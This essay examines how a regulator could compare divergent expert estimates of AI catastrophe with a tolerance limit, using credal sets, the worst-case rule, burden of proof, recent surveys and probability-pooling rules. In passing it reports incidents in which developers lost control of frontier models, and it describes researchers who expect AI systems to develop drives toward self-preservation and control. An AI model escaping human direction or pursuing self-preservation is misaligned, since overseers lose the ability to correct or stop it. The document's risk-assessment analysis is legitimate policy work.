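# Who decides which estimates of AI catastrophe count in a risk decision

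## How a set of risk estimates becomes a verdict

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries often decide whether to allow an activity by comparing the probability that it will cause a disaster with the highest probability they will accept. Governments and companies have begun to discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out thresholds beyond which the severe risks of an AI system would be intolerable.

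Comparing a risk estimate with a limit is easy when everyone agrees on the estimate, but informed people give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by orders of magnitude. A decision-maker then has to compare the limit with a set of estimates, and the result can depend on which estimates are in the set.

### What an estimate has to specify

An estimate is one assessor's probability that a stated AI catastrophe will happen within a stated period under stated conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) draws on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A probability has no clear meaning unless the scenario and consequences are also given.

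The first step is to define the catastrophe, because an assessor thinking of human extinction will usually give a far lower estimate than one thinking of a billion-dollar cyberattack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

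The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Aviation authorities count risk per flight-hour and nuclear authorities per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might fit the business cycle. But they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a twelve-month estimate could leave it out. A longer period also raises the estimate. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a century.

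The verdict also depends on conditions, above all how the developer releases the system. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that equals 1 when the public can use a model through the developer's interface. The factor falls below 1 when the developer restricts access to trusted users. It can rise above 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

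Finally, the assessor must decide which harms to attribute to the system. Under one test, which Koessler and colleagues borrow from law, a harm counts if it would not have occurred without the model. They think this test is too broad on its own, since it includes every case where the system made a marginal contribution, and they suggest that a limit might cover only direct effects. Where a danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks, they would usually measure how much the system increases it. That increase depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' systems. If each company's baseline also includes the systems it expects from its competitors, each can behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will.

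Two assessors who fill in these blanks differently may not disagree. Somebody has to check that both assessors answered the same question before anyone puts their numbers into one range.

### The tolerance limit

A tolerance limit, also called a risk threshold, tolerability limit or risk tolerance, is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will accept. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit, not the airlines or the manufacturers. For failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts into one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years.

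British nuclear regulation sets two limits on a member of the public's risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a principle that many industries share. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first published the reasoning behind such figures in February 1988, in a document on tolerable nuclear risk. It did so on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

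Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which British authorities put the unacceptable level at 1 in 10,000 a year for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss authorities put it at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times lower. A tolerance limit therefore reflects a judgement about values (how much danger a benefit is worth, and to whom) as well as engineering.

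AI developers have mostly avoided stating a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many policies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Companies tend to set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can perform some dangerous task. These thresholds are easier to test, but they don't establish how probable a catastrophe is. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state both a probability and a severity, partly because a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can hardly examine an implicit tolerance.

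### Why nobody can read the probability off a record of accidents

An analyst can estimate the risk of a common hazard, such as a car crash, by dividing the number of accidents by the number of journeys. For AI catastrophe, Koessler and colleagues note that assessors have little data from past incidents and must rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction.

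A clean safety record would also take a long time to become useful evidence. If the absence of accidents were the only evidence, showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. The systems would also have to stay comparable throughout, but AI capabilities change quickly and sometimes unpredictably. Older industries gradually became safer by learning from their accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that irreversible or global harms would remove that feedback, because the first data point might be the catastrophe itself.

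Estimating risk still requires judgement when some data exist. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues can start from an estimate of worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the success probabilities and attack volumes in their model are illustrative assumptions. For biological risk, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. A regulator who wants a probability therefore has to ask people for their estimates, which differ.

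### Five assessors and one limit

Suppose a developer wants to release a new AI system through a public interface, and a regulator will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe in the first year. The regulator asks a panel of five assessors to estimate this probability. Both the panel and the limit are invented. All five assessors use the same definition of catastrophe, the same period and the same release conditions.

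| Assessor | Probability of catastrophe | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times lower |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower |
| C | 1 in 50,000 | 5 times lower |
| D | 1 in 20,000 | half the limit |
| E | 1 in 100 | 100 times higher |

E's estimate is an outlier, meaning it is far from the others, but that does not by itself make it wrong. It also does not rest on the kind of misunderstanding described above, because E means the risk over one year. If E had meant a century, the yearly figure would fall to roughly 1 in 10,000 and most of the disagreement would disappear.

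The regulator could pool the five estimates into one, but the panel's arithmetic mean is above the limit and its geometric mean is below it. The regulator could instead keep the estimates separate as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions used to represent belief in place of a single distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function and together make up a single state of belief. For an event that either happens or does not, one number specifies the distribution, so the panel's five estimates form a credal set with five members.

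An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the highest. For a catastrophe in the first year, these are 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. A safe first year has a lower probability of 99%, because the lower probability of an event and the upper probability of its opposite always add up to one.

One reason to prefer a set of probabilities to a single number is that the evidence may not support a definite figure. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that a person can see this clearly, and that naming a figure anyway would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) make a similar point about a decision-maker taking expert advice on a business venture that will fail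 if the planet warms by three or four degrees within ten years. Past frequencies are no guide and the experts disagree, so she may well wonder why any single probability should be the correct one.

### The worst-case rule

The admissible range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate that a decision-maker treats as credible. A cautious decision-maker may then apply the worst-case rule and accept an activity only if the highest admissible estimate is within the tolerance limit. With all five assessors on the panel, the highest estimate is E's 1 in 100, so the regulator rejects the release. If E is left off the panel, the highest is D's 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit, and the regulator accepts the release.

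The regulator could dismiss any one of A, B, C or D and would still reject the release because of E. The number of experts who hold each view doesn't matter either. In an example from Crès and colleagues, nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, so the range is 0.1 to 0.4. The range would be the same if nine said 0.1 and one said 0.4. They consider taking the whole range at face value perhaps too extreme, and they develop narrower sets from weighted averages of the experts' opinions.

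Decision theory has a similar rule that compares options and needs no preset limit. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected gain under every distribution in the credal set, then picks the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) calls this rule Γ-maximin and describes it as a game against an opponent who chooses the least favourable distribution in the set.

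Suppose a release brings a benefit *b*, a catastrophe causes a loss *L*, and refusal brings nothing. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected gain from release is *b* − *pL*. This gain is lowest at the upper probability, where it is at least zero only if that probability is no greater than *b*/*L*. That ratio acts as the tolerance limit. A limit of 1 in 10,000 fits a regulator who thinks that a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as the release is good.

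### Three outcomes and the burden of proof

If every admissible estimate is within the limit, as with A to D, or every one exceeds it, as would happen if the whole panel thought like E, the regulator has a robust verdict. Such a verdict holds under every admissible estimate, so the regulator need not find out which assessor is right. If the range straddles the limit, as it does with all five, some estimates support release and others refusal, and the regulator cannot decide from the credal set alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general difficulty, since it is unclear how to act when the members of the committee disagree about the best action.

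The verdict then depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the system is safe enough, a single credible estimate above the limit is enough to reject the application, which is the worst-case rule. If the regulator must show that the system is too dangerous, a single credible estimate below the limit is enough for release. The developer then needs only A, and including or excluding E does not change the outcome.

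Several proposals for AI put the burden of proof on the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have companies show that their models operate within established risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for safety cases, in which a developer presents a structured argument, with evidence, that the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while the system is in use. The case for this is strongest where harm is irreversible, because wrongly refusing a release only delays or forfeits its benefits. The objection is that estimates of the risk vary widely. If some assessors will always put it at 1 in 100, no release will ever pass, whatever the developer does.

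When the range of risk estimates straddles the limit, the decision need not be an immediate yes or no. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict decision rule. They would let a breach of the limit trigger a milder response: notifying the company's board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto, or having outsiders run an extra round of tests. This allows more time and may narrow the range. If the disagreement remains after the tests, someone must still bear the burden of proof.

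### Admissible estimates and admissible options

Decision theory uses the word "admissible" differently, to describe options. An option is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Release and refusal are both admissible for the regulator, whatever the panel says, because refusal is better if release would lead to a catastrophe and release is better otherwise.

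A stricter notion, E-admissibility (the E is unrelated to assessor E), requires that an option be the best one under at least one distribution in the credal set. Troffaes gives an example in which the option chosen by worst-case reasoning fails this test. Someone must choose one of six bets on a coin, knowing only that the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 either way. Another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value is only 2.28 if the probability of heads is 28%. The fixed payment has the highest worst-case expected value of the six, so Γ-maximin selects it. But for every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value, so the fixed payment is not E-admissible.

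An admissible estimate, by contrast, is a number that the decision-maker has agreed to treat as credible. If the regulator's costs and benefits match the limit of 1 in 10,000, release is the only E-admissible option when the set contains only the estimates from A to D. Once the regulator adds E's estimate, refusal becomes E-admissible too, and the worst-case rule selects it.

Troffaes starts from an existing credal set, and none of these rules determines what belongs in it. Touzet and colleagues leave the final design of the institutions to policymakers, but they sketch one arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed beforehand. An estimate like E's could enter or leave the range at any of those steps. On this panel, including or excluding E's estimate determines whether the system is released to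 the public, even if the limit and the decision rule stay the same, so the central question is who may make that choice.

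## Present estimates of AI catastrophe and whose estimates they are

The five assessors on the invented panel agreed on a definition of catastrophe, a period and release conditions before they gave their numbers. Real estimates come mostly from surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose organisers ask different groups different questions. When the question is about extinction or mass death this century, median answers run from below 1% to 25%, and individual answers from zero to 99%. The answers differ partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because the questions differ. A regulator has to separate these two causes before treating the numbers as one admissible range.

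### Surveys published in 2026

The newest forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

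To get a single figure from these answers, someone has to decide how likely each scenario is. A person who thought slow progress three times as likely as rapid progress, and ignored everything in between, would get 4% by 2100, or 8% with the weights reversed. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

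Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, gave more pessimistic answers in February 2026. They estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, with a low of 5% and a high of 95%.

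The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other causes. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The sample matters even more than the wording. People who think the danger is negligible rarely become leaders in a field that exists to reduce it, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

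The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, including current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. The institute collected their answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050, so the median estimate must be below 5%.

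The survey also asked how much risk respondents would accept, which most surveys of this kind leave out. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* defines that level as the threshold respondents would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Unless many people skipped one of the questions, some respondents must have put the risk below 5% and still found it too high. After the survey closed, there were several incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, and the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, expects that the answers would have been different after those incidents.

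The highest figures for a short period come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread their probability for the next five years across five levels of severity. Assuming that governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave a catastrophic outcome a mean probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

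These figures depend on a low threshold for catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did intangible damage on a civilisational scale. The financial condition is far easier to meet than the death toll, since $100 billion is a fifth of the yearly cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues start from. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, so a regulator cannot add the 24 figures together.

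*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This is a view about policy, so it does not add a number to the range of estimates. Researchers could hold it whether they put the risk at 50% or think even 1% is too much.

### Earlier figures from researchers and forecasters

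In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on AI and other dangers. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a gap remained after months of argument.

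The largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In one version of the extinction question, the median probability given for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years was 5%. The response rate was 15%, according to the *FAQ* on the survey's method from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024.

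Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that several questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, a machine that can outperform humans at every task. Not every AI researcher accepts that assumption. Someone who thinks such a machine is unlikely could give a high probability of disaster if it is built but a very low probability of disaster overall.

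### Why a worry is not a probability

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict these figures. Its researchers asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to the summer of 2024. The team read and coded 3,718 answers by hand (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them and the alignment or control of AI in 4.0%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were all more common. The response rate was about 4%, according to AI Impacts.

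The question behind the 3.4% made researchers choose among risks, so the figure is neither a probability of catastrophe nor the share of researchers who think one is likely. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still name misinformation because it is already happening, while another who puts extinction at 0.1% may name extinction because the loss would be so great. The same researchers could therefore give a median estimate of 5% for extinction in one survey and rarely name it in the other.

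In the Delphi study, experts' concern about a risk did not always match its estimated severity. When Saeri and colleagues had all their experts pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth. The same risk ranked only twentieth for expected severity. Part of this difference may come from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

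O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, defend the open-ended question by arguing that surveys of probabilities mask the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. This is a fair criticism of medians, which hide the spread around them. But a regulator with a numerical limit still needs a number, and a ranking of worries cannot provide one. A regulator can learn from the UCL survey which harms researchers want addressed first.

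### Similar questions put to different groups

The 2023 researchers and the 2026 summit attendees answered similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researchers' median estimate was 5% and the attendees' was 25%. The attendees could include causes other than AI, which would raise their figure, but their question covered about 26 fewer years, which would lower it. Neither difference obviously explains the fivefold gap, and the way the organisers selected the two groups is a better explanation.

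Estimates also differ between groups on another question from the 2023 survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of the survey's respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. It characterises them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals whose views are fairly common in the AI safety community.

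Superforecasters sometimes give higher estimates of AI harm than experts do. In the 2026 LEAP wave, panellists also estimated the chance that AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. A regulator who wanted low estimates therefore could not rely on the same group for every question.

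Estimates can vary much more within a group than between group medians. Seven participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in a million to 37%. The 59 summit attendees' estimates ranged only from 5% to 95%, because hardly anyone with a very low estimate attended.

Field cites well-known individuals at both extremes. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Some high estimates come from people at the companies that build these systems. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Tom's Hardware's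 *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributes a similar figure, for the next ten years alone, to a safety researcher at Anthropic.

### What separates the camps

Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship in which he was taking part. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical concepts, but he did not collect probabilities.

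The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want slower development. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

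The camps also disagree about whether the dangerous systems will arrive. Field asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers' answers averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry. Two experts could therefore agree on LEAP's figures for both rapid and slow progress and still give very different overall estimates, because they disagree about which is more likely.

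Field attributes scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity with safety research. For instance, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

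The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry might also lead people to read the safety literature, which would produce the same correlation. In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for him to conclude that the reading had an effect. Reading a short text is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but the result does not support the idea that information alone would bring the camps into agreement.

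The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A regulator that chose assessors for their knowledge of safety research would probably get higher estimates than one that chose them for their engineering background. Both groups could fairly call themselves experts. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

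### How much comes from the question

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% when the question asked about future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but 10% when it asked about human inability to control future AI causing the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong apparently made the outcome seem more likely.

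The definition of catastrophe affects estimates more than the choice of forecasters does. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the speed of progress, of one that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. These estimates from a single group differ by a factor of at least 12, compared with a factor of eight between superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

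The Delphi study's low threshold also explains much of the gap between its estimates and those of the forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier tournaments put the risk by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but for a catastrophe with about 800 million deaths instead of the Delphi study's one million. Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those measures brief, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

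These comparisons suggest that much of the difference between headline figures would disappear if everyone answered the same question. Individuals would still disagree widely. The tournament's participants all answered one question about extinction by 2100, and their answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### From all of AI to one release

The regulator's limit in the invented case was 1 in 10,000 for one system in its first year. Most of the estimates above cover all AI systems built over several decades. A regulator would at least have to convert them to the risk from one system in its first year before comparing them with that limit.

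The easier conversion is from a probability over the whole period to a yearly probability. If the yearly probability *q* stays constant, the probability over *T* years is *P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*, so *q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). The table shows the yearly probabilities this formula gives for the main estimates.

| Whose estimate | Stated probability | Constant yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: experts, dangerous capabilities, no additional measures | 21.5% over 5 years | 1 in 21 |
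| 2026 summit attendees: extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 25% before 2100 | 1 in 260 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, over 10% of people die, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 |
| Grace and colleagues: AI researchers, extinction or disempowerment | 5% over 100 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2022 tournament: AI experts, extinction | 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, over 10% of people die, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 |
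| 2022 tournament: superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |

A constant yearly risk is a crude assumption. LEAP's medians for rapid progress imply a risk of about 1 in 450 a year until the end of 2030, and roughly half that after 2050. An average over the whole century would understate the risk in the years when the regulator has to decide.

Converting an estimate for all AI systems into one for a single system is harder. Suppose the total risk this century is 10%, and that every release adds the same small, independent risk in its first year. With 100 releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 950, more than ten times the limit. With 1,100 releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,400, which is within the limit. Whether a system passes therefore depends on a guess about how many systems developers will release, even when the expert's estimate stays the same.

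In reality, the risk would differ between releases. A minor update to an old model may add almost nothing, while the first system that can carry out AI research without human help might account for a large share of the century's risk. Some of the danger might come from systems that developers use only internally, because they can lose control of those too. Refusing one release may remove little risk if a competitor is about to release something similar.

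Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero estimate don't determine how risky either of them would consider a particular system. Yampolskiy could consider a small translation model harmless, and someone who estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe over the whole century could attribute most of it to the one system now awaiting approval. To compare their views with the limit, the regulator would have to ask each of them how much releasing this system under these conditions would add to the probability of catastrophe in the first year after release.

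## Pooling estimates into one number or keeping them as a set

A regulator who has asked every assessor about the same release still has to compare several estimates with one limit. The regulator can pool the estimates into one number or keep them as a credal set. For the invented panel, changing only the pooling rule can change the verdict.

### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If assessor *i* gives the probability *p*ᵢ, and the decision-maker gives that assessor a weight *w*ᵢ, the pooled probability is

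*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and equal weights produce the ordinary mean. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The mean is 50%. If the third epidemiologist does not work on polio, the decision-maker might cut her weight to one fifth and give the others two fifths each, which lowers the pooled figure to 46%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, mention a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that used equal weights to estimate the frequency of reactor accidents.

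Geometric pooling multiplies the estimates instead of adding them. The decision-maker first calculates

*G* = *p*₁^*w*₁ × … × *p*ₙ^*w*ₙ and *H* = (1 − *p*₁)^*w*₁ × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)^*w*ₙ.

The pooled probability is *G* / (*G* + *H*). Dividing by *G* + *H* makes the probabilities of the event and its opposite add up to 1. For the epidemiologists, *G* is 0.438 and *H* is 0.458, so the result is about 49%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the same answer.

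The median is the middle estimate, or the mean of the middle two if the number of estimates is even. It works well for a yes-or-no question, but with more than two outcomes the medians may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two, every outcome has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

| Rule, with equal weights | Result for the panel | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
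|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling (mean) | about 1 in 500 | 20 times higher |
| Geometric pooling | about 1 in 25,000 | 2.5 times lower |
| Median | 1 in 50,000 | 5 times lower |

The mean is so high because E's estimate makes up 99% of the sum. Geometric pooling in effect averages the orders of magnitude, so E's estimate has much less influence on the result, even though it is far from the other four. If A to D share the remaining weight equally, a linear pool exceeds the limit once E's weight passes 0.8%, while a geometric pool exceeds it only once E's weight reaches about a third.

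The mean, the median and geometric pooling each give the number closest to the panel's estimates, but by different measures of distance. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances to the estimates, and the median minimises the sum of the distances. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which geometric pooling minimises.

A weakness of geometric pooling is that any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because one zero makes the whole product zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that no single member can do this in a linear pool. If one of the 2022 tournament participants who ruled out extinction from AI joined the panel and gave this release a zero too, the geometric pool would fall to zero whatever E thought. Stewart and Ojea Quintana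 restrict geometric pooling to probabilities above zero to avoid a related breakdown in which every outcome ends up with zero, but that restriction already excludes some estimates.

### What each rule assumes about the evidence

The correct pooling rule depends on how the assessors' evidence is related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which various rules recover the right probability and checks the results by simulation.

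Averaging is right when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one of them applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 30% chance of being true on one and 80% on the other, its overall chance is 55%. Crès and colleagues interpret a linear pool of experts similarly. The decision-maker behaves as if one expert has access to the truth, and each expert's weight is the probability of being that expert. Equal weights on the panel therefore mean a 20% chance that E is right. If E is right, the risk is 1 in 100, so the overall risk is at least 1 in 500.

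If the assessors hold separate pieces of evidence about the same case, averaging their estimates understates the strength of their combined evidence. Suppose one model uses an image and another uses the accompanying text, both start from even odds, and each estimates that a claim is 80% likely to be true. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, multiplying the odds gives the correct combined probability of 94%. When the starting probability is not 50%, the calculation must also count it only once.

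The panel's result would depend mostly on that correction. If all five assessors had started from 1 in 100,000 and then found independent evidence, their combined estimate would be about 1 in 100. If they had started from 1 in 10,000, it would be about 1 in a million, because the estimates of A to D would all become evidence of safety and together outweigh E's evidence of danger. A regulator cannot use this method without knowing where the assessors started.

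Geometric pooling is right when the assessors all report the same evidence, because it avoids counting that evidence repeatedly. But calibrated assessors with the same evidence would give the same estimate, so shared evidence cannot explain a panel that disagrees. Geometric pooling is also right for two independent assessors who start from even odds and exaggerate by doubling the log odds, so that each reports 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1. With five assessors, each would have to multiply the log odds by five for geometric pooling to be right.

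Assessors of AI risk probably share some evidence, such as published test results, and have some that others lack. Tammet and colleagues simulated two reports that each drew on one shared and one private observation. No single weight on the log-odds recovered the right probability, because the necessary correction changed from case to case. The researchers also cite forecasting studies in which multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1 improved accuracy. A factor of 1.5 would put the panel's risk at about 1 in 4 million, lower than any of the five assessors' estimates.

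They do not cover the median, and it is hard to say how the assessors' evidence would have to be related for the middle estimate to be correct in general. The median's attraction is practical, since it would be the same whether E's estimate were 1 in 100 or 1 in 2.

The choice of pooling rule would matter less if the threshold were 50%, because for any two estimates, averaging, geometric pooling and multiplying the odds give results on the same side of 50%. At other thresholds, they can lead to different decisions. In one simulation, a system had to decide whether to send an answer for review. Review cost a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, and using a mismatched pooling rule raised the avoidable cost by about 10%. Regulators of catastrophic risk use thresholds much further from 50%, where the rules' results can differ by orders of magnitude.

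### Conditions that single-number rules break

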